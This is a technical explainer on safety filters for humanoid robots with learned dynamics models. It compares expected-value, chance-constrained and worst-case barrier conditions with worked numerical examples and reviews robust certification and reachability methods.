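# Expected and worst-case safety guarantees for humanoid robots with learned dynamics models

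## How a safety layer works on a walking robot

A safety layer, also called a safety filter, is a program that changes a robot's command as little as possible so that a stated safety condition holds. On a humanoid robot, it usually sits between the source of the walking commands (a person with a joystick, or a route planner) and the controller that moves the legs. The layer has to predict where a command will take the robot a moment later, but nobody has an exact model of a walking humanoid. Engineers therefore learn part of the model from recordings of the robot and write the safety condition to leave room for prediction errors. They can require safety on average over the errors that the learned model predicts, or safety against every error in a bounded set.

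In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) deliberately steered a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid that stands 1.32 m tall and weighs about 40 kg, straight at a pedestrian. The joystick produces a velocity command made up of forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Without the safety layer, that command would go straight to the walking controller and the robot would walk into the pedestrian. With the layer running, an onboard laser scanner locates the pedestrian, and a hundred times a second the layer replaces the command with the closest one that it predicts to be safe. The robot slows or moves to one side while the user is still pushing the stick forward.

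### The controller underneath

The walking controller is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. A simulated robot moves, a reward function scores the movement, and training adjusts the network to raise the score. Zakka, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a typical set-up in *mjlab*, an open-source training framework. The network receives motion-sensor readings, the direction of gravity, the joint positions and velocities, its own previous output and the commanded velocity. In *ADAPT* (2026), which trains G1 controllers in that framework, the network outputs an offset for each joint angle fifty times a second, and a simple feedback loop on the robot drives the joints to the resulting angles.

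Engineers call such a controller a black box. They can run it and measure what the robot does, but they cannot tell from the network's weights how far the torso will travel after a command of 0.5 m/s, or add a rule by editing those weights.

The natural place for a rule is the reward, which is a weighted sum. One term in *ADAPT* is 2·exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the error in horizontal velocity in metres per second. An error of 0.1 m/s lowers that term by about 4%, so training corrects it only weakly. Penalties for foot slip and for exceeding joint limits are added to the same kind of sum, so a network that occasionally breaks a limit can still get the higher total. Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) describe an example in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*. When they gave an existing motion-tracking network a reference motion in which the arms cross, the simulated robot hit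 itself, even though designers know about self-collision beforehand and often penalise it in training.

A rule introduced after training is harder to enforce because the training objective has no term for it. Engineers have to write a new term, choose its weight, retrain, and check the new gait on the robot. Retraining may also change how the robot walks in ways unrelated to the rule.

There is a reasonable case for training the safety constraint into the policy. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) filters the simulated robot's actions during training and adds a reward that favours actions the filter would leave unchanged. The trained G1 then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. Yang and colleagues object that a runtime filter must stay in the loop permanently and solve an optimisation at every control step, and that a network trained without the constraint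 can end up behaving too cautiously. Their approach seems right for a rule that will never change. But around people on a pavement, the required distance may change from one site to the next. A runtime filter that takes the distance as a parameter is easier to adapt, and it still checks commands after training has ended.

A runtime safety layer can sit before the network, where it edits the commands going in, or after it, where it edits what goes to the joints. Morton and colleagues tried both on a robot that swings its hand at a table. Editing the reference motion made the reference safe, but the network overshot it and the hand still went too far. A second filter on the joint torques fixed this. That filter needs a model of the whole body's dynamics, including which feet are on the ground. A layer before the network can use a much cruder model, but its predictions are wrong by some amount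 at every step.

### The safe set and the barrier condition

The safe set is the set of states x that the robot must stay in. A barrier function h describes this set, with h(x) positive inside it, zero on its edge and negative outside. For one person in the way, the robot and the person can be treated as discs, and h can be the clearance between them, which is the distance between their centres minus the two radii. If the robot's radius is 0.38 m and the person's is 0.3 m, centres 1.18 m apart give h = 0.5 m.

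Commands go out at regular ticks, so the condition has to run from one tick to the next. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, carried barrier functions over from continuous time to systems that move in steps, and used them to steer a two-legged robot among moving obstacles. The discrete-time barrier condition is

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ α·h(xₖ)

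where the decay factor α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the current barrier value that must be left at the next step. With α = 0 the next state only has to be safe, and the robot may rush to the edge in a single step. With α close to 1 the clearance may shrink only a little at a time.

Suppose the model is exact, the robot starts in the safe set, and the condition holds at every step. Then

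h(x₁) ≥ α·h(x₀), and h(x₂) ≥ α·h(x₁) ≥ α²·h(x₀), and so on,

so h(xₖ) ≥ αᵏ·h(x₀) ≥ 0 for every k.

The clearance can decay no faster than a geometric sequence that never goes below zero. The resulting property is called forward invariance. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) defines a set as forward invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it at every later step. The argument doesn't cover the time between ticks, though at 0.5 m/s and ten ticks a second the robot moves only 5 cm in that time.

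The layer turns the condition into a choice of command. Let u_des be the command from the joystick and F(x, u) the state that the model predicts after command u. The layer sends

the u that minimises ‖u − u_des‖² subject to h(F(x, u)) ≥ α·h(x).

If the joystick command meets the condition, the layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer replaces it with the closest command that does. For a robot that follows commands exactly, the condition caps the speed of approach at (1 − α)·h/Δt, where Δt is the length of a step. With α = 0.9 and steps of 0.1 s, the approach speed in metres per second may not exceed the clearance in metres. At a clearance of 0.3 m, a command of 0.4 m/s towards the person and 0.3 m/s across becomes 0.3 m/s towards and 0.3 m/s across. The sideways part stays the same because it does not bring the robot closer to a round obstacle.

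Some command must always satisfy the condition, or the optimisation has no solution. In this small model, standing still satisfies it because h does not change, but a real humanoid cannot stop instantly in mid-stride.

### Position, heading and everything else

The function F is where the walking robot comes in. A G1 with 23 driven joints needs 58 numbers for its mechanical state: an angle and a rate for each joint, plus the position, orientation and velocities of the torso. Nobody wants to predict all that a hundred times a second through a black-box controller, and the question of whether the robot touches a person depends on very little of it. So the layer uses a reduced-order model, a simple model that stands in for the whole robot. The usual choice for walking has three numbers, the position of the torso on the floor (pₓ and p_y) and its heading θ, and it assumes that the robot moves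 at the commanded velocity:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt·uₖ + dₖ, with x = (pₓ, p_y, θ) and u = (vₓ, v_y, ω).

Here ω is the turning rate, and the last term, d, is the residual, which is the difference between what the reduced-order model predicts and what the robot does. If d were always zero, the geometric argument above would suffice.

This arrangement is called a layered architecture. The planner or joystick supplies a desired velocity, the safety layer adjusts it using three numbers, the network turns the adjusted velocity into joint angles, and feedback loops in the joints turn those into torques. The safety layer doesn't need access to the internal workings of the layers below it.

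This can work well even without the residual. Compton, Olkin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models*, put a filter based on a simple continuous-time point model between a learned navigation network and a frozen walking controller on a G1. They ran ten trials per obstacle type with the filter and ten without. The robot never collided with obstacles like those in training, with or without the filter. Without the filter, it collided in two of ten runs on ladders with cardboard tubes sticking out and in four of ten on thin tubes hung at head height. With the filter, it collided in none of these runs, though the ladder runs took longer, averaging 11.0 s instead of 7.5 s. Twenty clean runs on unfamiliar obstacles are encouraging but limited evidence, because a filter that failed one run in ten would still produce twenty clean runs about 12% of the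 time.

The residual combines several kinds of error, of which tracking lag is probably the easiest to analyse. *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Compton, Cohen and Ames, 2024) isolates it in a toy example of a point on a line whose velocity gradually catches up with the command. The filter uses a model that responds instantly. Every command it sends is safe for that model, but in simulation the lagging point crosses the edge unless the filter's condition includes a buffer.

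As an example with the speed cap above, suppose a robot approaches a person at 0.5 m/s with 0.5 m of clearance, and its speed responds to commands with a time constant of half a second. If the command always equals the cap, the clearance after t seconds is 0.5·e⁻ᵗ·cos t metres. The clearance reaches zero after about 1.6 s, and the robot goes as far as 3.4 cm past the edge before it backs out.

Foot slip and gait sway also contribute to d. When the standing foot slides, the torso doesn't end up where the command would have put it. Penalizing slip in the training reward makes this rarer but doesn't rule it out. Gait sway occurs because a biped shifts its weight from one foot to the other, which moves its torso from side to side even when the command is to walk straight.

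The rest is ordinary model error, where the robot does not walk at the commanded speed or in the commanded direction. In a simulated example in *TAPNAV* (2026), at speeds of at most 0.2 m/s, heading errors built up from one target to the next and a velocity-tracking controller drifted off its route. At 0.5 m/s, a heading error of 10 degrees moves the robot nearly 9 cm sideways from its intended path every second.

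Running widens the gap between commanded and actual speed. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1500 m race in which a G1's running network received only speed and turning-rate commands. The logged speed command was 4.0 m/s for nearly the whole race, but the official time gives an average of 3.23 m/s. Moving slower than commanded is harmless when the robot is approaching someone but dangerous when the safety layer has just told it to back away, so the sign of the residual matters as much as its size.

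The same team found that the G1's built-in velocity estimate reversed sign during part of every running step. Because d comes from measured states, it includes measurement errors, and a model trained on such data will learn those errors as if they were real motion.

### One step with numbers

The robot is again in front of the pedestrian, with a clearance of 0.5 m, a forward command of 0.5 m/s, a step of 0.1 s and α = 0.9. The model predicts a clearance of 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 m after the step. The condition requires at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 m. The predicted clearance exactly meets this minimum, so the layer does not change the command.

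If the torso travels 3 cm further than predicted, the clearance is 0.42 m and the condition fails. The robot has not hit anyone and is still well inside the safe set, but it is no longer guaranteed to stay there, because the proof requires every inequality to hold.

Whether that matters depends on the residual over the following steps. If it carries the robot an extra 3 cm towards the edge at every step, the clearance follows h → 0.9h − 0.03, and the robot is over the edge at the tenth step, one second later, even though the layer has lowered the speed at each tick. With an exact model, the robot would still have had 17 cm of clearance. An extra 3 cm per step is 0.3 m/s of unplanned motion, which is a lot to sustain. But even 1 cm per step, or 0.1 m/s, takes the robot over the edge at the eighteenth step, and a tracking error of that size reduced a reward term by 4% in training.

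The robot can also leave the safe set when the residual averages zero. If the residual alternates between 3 cm towards the person and 3 cm away, the clearance shrinks as before and settles into a cycle around zero, with the robot 1.6 cm outside the safe set at every second step.

The obvious fix is to add a residual to the prediction before choosing the command. If the layer assumes a residual of 3 cm towards the person at each step, it cuts the allowed speed at 0.5 m of clearance from 0.5 m/s to 0.2 m/s and stops the robot 0.3 m short of the edge, even on the many steps where the true residual is close to zero or points the other way. If it assumes zero, it permits the full 0.5 m/s and the sequences above can happen. Any layer of this kind has to use some value of d, or some set of values, in its prediction, and the question is whether to use the average residual or the worst one that could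 occur.

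## Three ways to state a safety condition under uncertainty

The layer sends each command before the residual has happened, so the next barrier value is still uncertain when the layer makes its choice. The condition h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ α·h(xₖ) therefore has to become a condition on a range of possible next values. There are three common ways to write it:

- Worst-case condition: h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ α·h(xₖ) for every residual d in a given bounded set
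- Chance constraint: P[h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ α·h(xₖ)] ≥ 1 − p
- Expected condition: E[h(xₖ₊₁)] ≥ α·h(xₖ)

Here P is the probability and E the average over the possible residuals, given everything the robot has measured so far. The number p is the failure probability that engineers accept at each step, so p = 0.05 gives a 95% chance constraint. Of the commands that satisfy the chosen condition, the layer still sends the one closest to the joystick's. If the residual were always zero, all three conditions would reduce to the original one.

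The conditions differ in what engineers need to know about the residual. For the worst-case condition, they need a bound, such as "the torso never ends up more than 3 cm from the predicted position", but no probabilities. For a chance constraint, they need a quantile, the value that h(xₖ₊₁) falls below with probability p. If that value is at least α·h(xₖ), the constraint holds.

The expected condition requires a distribution, or at least enough information about one to average h over it. When h is linear in position, the mean residual is enough. When h is curved, the average of h differs from h at the average state. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) describes the exact average as generally intractable and uses a covariance-based correction instead.

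The probability distribution over possible dynamics can come from data that the system collects as it runs. *Probabilistic Safety Constraints for Learned High Relative Degree System Dynamics* (Khojasteh, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) uses Bayesian learning to update this distribution with each observation, then uses the distribution to put a chance constraint on a barrier function.

### One gamble under all three

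Let h be the clearance to a pedestrian in metres. It is 0.2 m now and α = 0.9, so the next clearance should be at least 0.18 m. Suppose that after a certain command the clearance will be 0.3 m with probability 0.9 and −0.4 m with probability 0.1. A negative clearance means that the two discs overlap, so one step in ten ends in a collision. (The numbers are invented, and nobody would let a walking controller this erratic near people, but they keep the arithmetic short.)

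The average is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.23 m. This is more than 0.18 m, so the command meets the expected condition and the layer would send it. If the robot faced the same odds at ten ticks in a row, it would hit the pedestrian within one second about 65% of the time.

The command fails the worst-case condition because −0.4 m is below 0.18 m, regardless of how likely that outcome is. Whether it meets the chance constraint depends on p. The clearance reaches 0.18 m with probability 0.9, so the command fails a 95% constraint but meets an 85% one.

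The conditions also differ in how far they would let the layer move the command. The reduced-order model adds the residual to the commanded motion, so if the residual's distribution does not depend on the command, changing the command shifts both outcomes by the same distance. The expected condition would let the robot end the step 5 cm closer to the pedestrian, which means moving 0.5 m/s faster at ten ticks a second. The 85% chance constraint would let it end 12 cm closer, but the average clearance would then be 0.11 m, which fails the expected condition. A command can also pass the expected condition and fail a 95% constraint, as the original command does.

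To satisfy the worst-case condition or the 95% constraint, the layer would have to shift both outcomes 58 cm away from the pedestrian in a single step. The robot would have to retreat 5.8 m/s faster, which a walking humanoid cannot do, so the optimisation has no solution. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) notes that engineers can add a slack variable in such cases, an extra term that lets the layer miss the condition by a small amount. The layer then always has a command to send, but the original guarantee no longer covers it.

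The worst-case condition is also stricter than a ban on collisions. If the unlucky outcome were 0.1 m instead of −0.4 m, the robot could not touch the pedestrian, but the command would still fail because 0.1 m is less than 0.18 m. The command would pass with α = 0, which only requires the next state to be safe.

### Chance constraints from partial information

The gamble's full distribution is known, but engineers rarely have that information. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) derives several conditions that guarantee a chance constraint with less information. These conditions use the margin, h(xₖ₊₁) − α·h(xₖ), which is positive when the barrier condition holds with room to spare. In the gamble, the margin is either 0.12 m or −0.58 m, with an average of 0.05 m and a standard deviation of 0.21 m.

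If engineers know the average margin and an upper bound b on the margin, Markov's inequality guarantees the chance constraint when the average is at least b·(1 − p). With b = 0.12 m, the gamble's average margin of 0.05 m guarantees only about a 42% probability of safety, although the true probability is 90%.

If they know the average and the variance, Cantelli's inequality gives the requirement

average margin ≥ standard deviation × √((1 − p)/p).

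For an 85% constraint, the right-hand side is 0.21 × 2.38, or about 0.5 m, which is ten times the gamble's average margin. This large requirement is justified because a margin that is just below zero 95% of the time and about 0.93 m the rest of the time has nearly the same average and variance, and a layer that uses only those two numbers cannot rule it out.

In the scenario approach of Mestres and colleagues, the safety layer takes a set of recorded residuals and looks for a command that meets the barrier condition for every one of them. This is a worst-case condition that uses a sample instead of a bound on the residuals. In their simulations, 113 samples were enough for a constraint that holds with at least 90% probability, at 99% confidence, where the confidence level allows for an unlucky sample. An alternative that averages the margin over the samples and adds a safety allowance needed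 3,252. However, the scenario approach took about 80 ms per command in their Python code, compared with less than 4 ms for the other methods. That is too slow for a layer that runs 100 times a second, which has only 10 ms per command.

In the same simulations, Mestres and colleagues also tested a filter built on the expected condition. They modelled a four-legged robot in a corridor 1 m wide, with normally distributed sideways disturbances, and ran each filter 400 times. They set p = 0.1 per step, which over 20 steps guarantees only that about 12% of runs stay safe throughout. The filters built on chance constraints kept far more runs safe than that, but the filter built on the expected condition did not meet the guarantee.

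This comparison is somewhat unfair to the expected condition, which never guaranteed 90% per step. The simulations also used α = 0.01, and with α that low the average barrier value at the next step can be almost zero. However, the filter with the expected condition could still find a command in heavier noise than the others. It stopped finding commands at a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the scenario approach, 0.16 for Cantelli's inequality and 0.03 for Markov's.

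They also tested a chance-constraint filter on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, as it walked along a slanted ramp covered in slippery plates. A filter that assumed a zero residual consistently let the robot slide out of the safe set. The filter that used 5,000 recorded residuals kept it in the set in four of five runs. Five runs are too few to confirm a probability, but they show that the recorded residuals carried useful information about the slope.

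### The expected condition depends on how h is written

Many different barrier functions describe the same safe set. One family is

h = 1 − exp(−g × clearance),

where g is a positive number. It flattens out towards 1 far from the pedestrian and drops steeply once the clearance goes negative, and the larger g is, the sharper the bend. In the simulations for SHIELD, Yang and colleagues use this form with g = 0.5, multiplied by 10. The factor of 10 appears on both sides of the expected condition and cancels.

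The table applies the expected condition to the gamble for three versions of h. The last column gives the highest probability of the −0.4 m outcome at which the command would still satisfy the condition.

| Barrier function | Average of h at the next step | Required (0.9 × h now) | Result | Highest collision probability that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance in metres | 0.23 | 0.18 | Pass | 17% |
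| g = 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.086 | Pass | 15% |
| g = 5 | 0.060 | 0.569 | Fail | 3% |

The robot, the pedestrian and the safe set are the same in every row. With g = 5, the barrier value is 0.78 for a clearance of 0.3 m and −6.4 for an overlap of 0.4 m, so even a rare collision lowers the average substantially. The expected condition switches from accepting the command to rejecting it at a g of about 1.8. As g grows further, the tolerated probability of any given overlap shrinks towards zero, so in that limit the condition rejects every command that could lead to a collision.

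The worst-case requirement h ≥ 0 gives the same answer for every version of h, because all versions have the same sign at any given state. An overlap of 0.4 m is outside the safe set whatever g is. When α is above zero, the choice of h also affects the worst-case condition and the chance constraint, because 0.9 times the current barrier value corresponds to a slightly different clearance for each version: 0.18 m for plain clearance, 0.179 m at g = 0.5 and 0.168 m at g = 5. Both outcomes of the gamble are far from these thresholds, so the choice of h doesn't change whether the gamble satisfies either condition.

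This happens because h defines the safe set only by its sign, while the expected condition also uses its size. Averaging makes sense when the differences between values are meaningful. A 50% chance of losing £100 is comparable to a sure loss of £50, at least for someone who can afford either. But the definition of a barrier function doesn't specify how many steps at h = 0.3 make up for one at h = −0.4.

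In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) raise this problem for robot planning in general. Engineers can make an average more sensitive to rare disasters by reshaping the cost function, but Majumdar and Pavone warn that this can turn into "cost function hacking" and make the robot behave irrationally. They start from the premise that costs should be in money, so that the numbers have a meaning outside the robot. Barrier values have no such unit, and there is no obvious way to work out the right g from the cost of hitting somebody.

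However, the freedom to choose h for a given safe set can be useful. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura, 2025) passes h through an auxiliary function that falls as h rises, and requires that the average of the result not increase from one step to the next. Straight-line auxiliary functions give the usual bounds on the probability of leaving the safe set, and a well-chosen curved one can give tighter bounds for the same set. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* likewise ends with the reasonable suggestion that engineers optimise h without changing the safe set. But a report that a robot "meets the expected condition" means little unless it also states h and α.

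### How deep a violation is

The 85% chance constraint would give the same result for the gamble if the bad outcome were an overlap of 2 cm instead of 40 cm. Majumdar and Pavone give an extreme example. One controller has a cost of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. If engineers disregard the worst 30% of outcomes and compare the highest remaining costs, the second controller looks better, because 1.99 is less than 2.

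The expected condition accounts for the depth of a violation, which matters when the robot can leave the safe set without touching anything. SHIELD gives the robot a radius of 0.38 m, measured from its centre of mass, as a safety margin. With an overlap of 2 cm, the robot may only be passing uncomfortably close, while with an overlap of 40 cm it has walked into someone. It seems right for a safety condition to treat these differently.

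How much the depth counts still depends on h, though. With plain clearance, the two discs can overlap by at most 0.68 m, when their centres coincide. Replacing −0.4 m with −0.68 m still gives an average of 0.202 m, which passes. At a probability of 10%, no collision is deep enough to fail this command, because the nine steps at 0.3 m outweigh even the deepest overlap. The extra 10 cm of clearance on those steps benefits a pedestrian very little.

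For contact itself, the chance constraint's indifference to depth is less of a fault. Majumdar and Pavone accept that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions, and people who have to approve a robot would probably find "at most one failure in a thousand steps" easier to judge than an average barrier value. (A failure here includes any step on which the clearance shrinks too fast, so the probability of a collision at that step is usually lower than p.)

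Conditional value at risk is a compromise that averages over only the worst share of the outcomes. In the gamble, half of the worst 20% of outcomes are collisions, and the average clearance over that 20% is −0.05 m, so the command fails. Over the worst 60%, the average is 0.183 m, so the command just passes. Majumdar and Pavone favour measures of this family. Mestres and colleagues object that barrier conditions based on conditional value at risk can be quite conservative in practice and are tractable only for a small class of systems and constraints.

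The worst-case condition permits no violation of any depth as long as the residual stays in the bounded set, so engineers don't have to pick a probability or decide how bad a 10 cm overlap is. The guarantee holds at every step for as long as the layer can find a command. The drawback is that the condition makes the robot cautious. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a self-driving car that would never leave the garage if its only goal were never to crash.

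### When the disturbance has no bound

The worst-case condition also needs a bound to exist, and the normal distribution, which is the standard model of noise, has none. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames give a small example of what goes wrong. The state is a single number x, the safe set is |x| < 1, and the next state is the command plus standard normal noise:

xₖ₊₁ = uₖ + dₖ, with dₖ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

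The best command is always u = 0, which centers the noise in the safe set. Even then, the noise is standard normal and falls outside the range from −1 to 1 about 32% of the time, so the state leaves the safe set with that probability at every step. The chance of staying inside is 68% for one step, 15% for five steps and 2% for ten, and no controller can guarantee permanent safety.

The worst-case condition has no solution here, because for every command some value of the noise violates it. A 90% chance constraint has no solution either. The expected condition can have a solution at every state, depending on h. Take h = 1 − |x| and α = 0.2. With u = 0, the average of |x| at the next step is about 0.798, so the average of h is about 0.202. The condition requires at most 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, because h is never more than 1. The expected condition therefore holds at every step, although the state is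 outside the safe set at about a third of them. With h = 1 − x², which describes the same set, the average of h at the next step is exactly zero, so the condition fails everywhere inside the set, where h is positive.

A 2021 theorem on continuous-time systems stated that a system stays safe with probability 1 if it satisfies a condition on the average rate of change of the barrier function h. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproved it with a particle that moves at random along a line with no control. In this example, h is the particle's position and the safe set is the positive half of the line. The average rate of change of h is zero, which satisfies the condition wherever h is positive, but the particle eventually crosses to the negative side.

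The original theorem was Clark's, and several later papers had used it. The paper also proves a corrected condition that does give safety with probability 1, but it requires a push away from the edge that grows without limit as h approaches zero, which a robot with a top speed can't supply.

Cosner and colleagues (2023) state the impossibility result only for bounded safe sets, where a large enough disturbance eventually throws the state out. The safe set around one pedestrian is the whole floor apart from a disc, so a robot can keep backing away. This can make the total probability of ever hitting that pedestrian small, although never zero under normally distributed noise. A robot that has to stay in a corridor or stand in a queue can't keep backing away.

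The lack of a bound may also come from the model rather than the robot. A fitted normal distribution assigns some probability to a G1 jumping ten metres in a tenth of a second, but the robot cannot do this, so its true residual has some bound. It is difficult to find a bound that covers stumbles and is still small enough to leave the robot room to move.

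## Worst-case certification

Suppose engineers have settled on a bound for the model's error, for example that no footstep brings the robot more than 11 cm closer to the pedestrian than the model predicts. They can then prove in two lines that the robot never leaves the safe set. The harder part is ensuring that the safety layer always has a command that meets the conditions of the proof.

### From a disturbance set to a tighter rule

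The bound defines a disturbance set, which contains every residual the guarantee must cover. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats this set as part of the robot's operational design domain, the range of conditions under which it should work safely. Engineers can derive the set from the robot's mechanical limits or estimate it from recordings.

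The layer needs one command that works for every residual in the set, so the robot can't use one command for a slip to the left and another for a slip to the right. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a set of states as robust controlled invariant if, from each state in it, some command keeps the next state in the set under every allowed disturbance.

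Checking each candidate command against every residual can take a lot of computation. A cheaper way is to work out the shortfall bound δ, the most by which h can fall below its predicted average in one step:

E[h(xₖ₊₁)] − h(xₖ₊₁) ≤ δ for every residual in the set.

The layer then subtracts δ from the predicted average before it applies the barrier condition:

E[h(xₖ₊₁)] − δ ≥ α·h(xₖ).

The proof combines the two inequalities:

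h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ E[h(xₖ₊₁)] − δ ≥ α·h(xₖ).

This is the original barrier condition, so the robot stays in the safe set by the same geometric argument as with an exact model. The average is only a reference point, so the rule still needs no probabilities.

The tightened rule also determines where the robot may stand still. If standing still leaves the average of h unchanged, the rule becomes h − δ ≥ α·h, which rearranges to

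h ≥ δ/(1 − α).

The barrier condition lets h decrease by at most (1 − α)·h in one step, and the residual can reduce h by as much as δ. The robot may therefore stand still only where (1 − α)·h is at least δ.

### A walking example

Take a robot near a pedestrian, and let k count footsteps instead of control ticks. The barrier function is the one from SHIELD's simulations, h = 10 × (1 − exp(−0.5 × clearance)), so its upper bound B is 10. The robot currently has h = 1, which is a clearance of about 21 cm. The shortfall bound is δ = 0.5, or about 11 cm at that distance. The standard deviation of h after one footstep is σ = 0.1, or about 2 cm. The decay factor is α = 0.99, the value that Cosner and colleagues use in a one-dimensional simulation in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements of a robot.)

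| Decay factor α | Lowest h at which the robot may stand still | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 10 cm |
| 0.5 | 1 | 21 cm |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1.4 m |
| 0.99 | 50 | None, because h never exceeds 10 |

With an exact model, α = 0.99 would only make the robot approach very slowly, but here it means that the robot can't stand still anywhere. At h = 1, the average h after the next footstep has to be at least 0.99 + 0.5 = 1.49, so the robot must back away by 11 cm. The required retreat grows with distance, and at h = 9 (a clearance of 4.6 m) it is more than a metre in one footstep. Above about h = 9.6, no command satisfies the rule, because 0.99·h + 0.5 is more than 10.

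*Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) proves that a safe command exists at every state if h is a robust barrier function, but the definition of a robust barrier function already requires that some command satisfy the worst-case condition at every state. With the numbers above, h does not meet this requirement, so the theorem does not apply. The main task is to find an h, an α and a disturbance set that together meet it.

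The constant δ is part of the problem. Because this h flattens out with distance, an 11 cm residual changes it much less at 4 m than at 20 cm. If engineers recalculate δ for each distance, the robot may stand still at clearances above about 3.8 m. If they use plain clearance as h, the threshold is about 11 m, and neither distance is practical on a pavement.

Lowering α is a better remedy. With α = 0, the proof still holds and the robot may stand 10 cm from the pedestrian, but it may also cover the whole distance to that point in one footstep. The worst residual would then put it at the edge of the safe set, and it would have to get back to 10 cm in the next footstep. At three footsteps a second, the rate in Cosner and colleagues' simulation of a walking biped, that means moving backwards at 0.3 m/s. A humanoid can walk backwards that fast, but it may not be able to reverse that quickly from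 a forward stride.

### Certifying a larger set

Engineers can also leave the rule untightened and work out how far outside the safe set the robot could end up. They then prove a property called input-to-state safety. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) formulates it for continuous time, where the barrier condition may fail by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance.

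Cosner and colleagues give a version for discrete steps. If the layer enforces the expected condition E[h(xₖ₊₁)] ≥ α·h(xₖ) and h never falls more than δ below its average, then h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ α·h(xₖ) − δ. Applying this k times gives

h(xₖ) ≥ αᵏ·h(x₀) − δ·(1 + α + α² + … + αᵏ⁻¹).

The sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − α), so a robot that starts with h ≥ −δ/(1 − α) stays at or above that value as long as the layer can enforce the condition. When h is negative, α·h is closer to zero than h, so the rule makes the robot move back towards the safe set.

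In the walking example, the bound is 0.49 after one footstep and −0.015 after two, so the robot is guaranteed to stay in the safe set for only one footstep. After ten footsteps, the bound is about −3.9, which would allow two discs with radii of 38 cm and 30 cm to overlap by 66 cm, with their centres less than 3 cm apart. From the eleventh footstep on, the bound is lower than any value h can take, so the certificate rules out nothing.

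This doesn't mean the robot is likely to walk into the pedestrian, because h would have to fall short by five standard deviations at every footstep to reach the bound. Cosner and colleagues object to worst-case bounds because adversarial disturbances are uncommon in practice. In their simulations, probabilistic bounds were much less conservative.

A lower α makes input-to-state safety much more useful. With α = 0.5, h never falls below −1, which limits the overlap to 19 cm, and with α = 0 the overlap is at most 10 cm. Engineers can add about that much to the robot's radius so that the enlarged discs can overlap by this amount without a collision. The robot then keeps roughly the same distance as under the tightened rule.

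Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, point out that input-to-state safety in general certifies only a set larger than the original safe set, however small the disturbance. They work in continuous time and add a term γ₁·y + γ₂·y² to the barrier condition, where y measures how strongly the command can change the barrier function h. If the error in the executed command never exceeds γ₁, the robot stays in the original safe set. Otherwise, it stays in a larger set whose size depends on how far the error exceeds γ₁. Engineers can build the controller without knowing a bound on the error, and need one only to determine which guarantee holds.

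The method also covers errors in the robot's estimate of its own state, because a wrong estimate leads to a slightly wrong command. This matters for a humanoid whose velocity estimate is unreliable. However, Nanayakkara and colleagues show that their condition is guaranteed to be satisfiable only when the system's commands are unlimited, and a walking robot's speed is limited.

### Safety as a game

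The rules so far look one step ahead, using an h that engineers wrote by hand. Reachability analysis instead works out from which states the robot could stay safe for ever if the disturbance always did the worst possible thing. It treats safety as a game between the controller and an adversary who chooses the residual. Let g(x) be the margin to failure at state x, such as the clearance, and let f give the next state. The value of the game, V, satisfies the Isaacs equation:

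V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

V(x) is the smallest safety margin the robot reaches from state x when the controller and the adversary both play optimally. The adversary sees the controller's command before choosing the disturbance d. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest set in which any controller can keep the robot safe against every disturbance in the assumed set.

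In the walking example, suppose the robot is moving at 0.5 m/s and can't change the footstep it has already started, which will carry it 17 cm forward. The adversary can add 11 cm to that footstep. After that, the robot can retreat by at least 11 cm per footstep, which cancels whatever the adversary does. The value V is therefore the clearance minus 28 cm. With 25 cm of clearance the robot looks safe, but V is −3 cm, so a perfect adversary would cause a collision. If the robot could not retreat by 11 cm per footstep, V would be negative at every distance, because the adversary could keep closing the gap.

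Oh and colleagues prove that V is itself a robust barrier function. Wherever V ≥ 0, the best command against the worst residual keeps V at least as high as it is now, and therefore at least α·V for any α between 0 and 1. So a command that satisfies the barrier condition exists there even with α = 0.99, though it may be to step back 11 cm at every footstep.

V is hard to compute. Engineers can solve the Isaacs equation on a grid for a system with a few state variables, but not for a walking robot with dozens.

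### Learning the game by adversarial reinforcement learning

Oh and colleagues approximate V with neural networks. One network, the critic, estimates the worst margin that will follow a given state, command and disturbance. A second network learns commands that raise this estimate, and a third learns disturbances that lower it. The disturbance network learns faster than the controller, so it stays close to the best attack on the current controller. Afterwards, it trains further against controllers saved from several training runs, because the safety layer will send commands that no single trained controller would produce.

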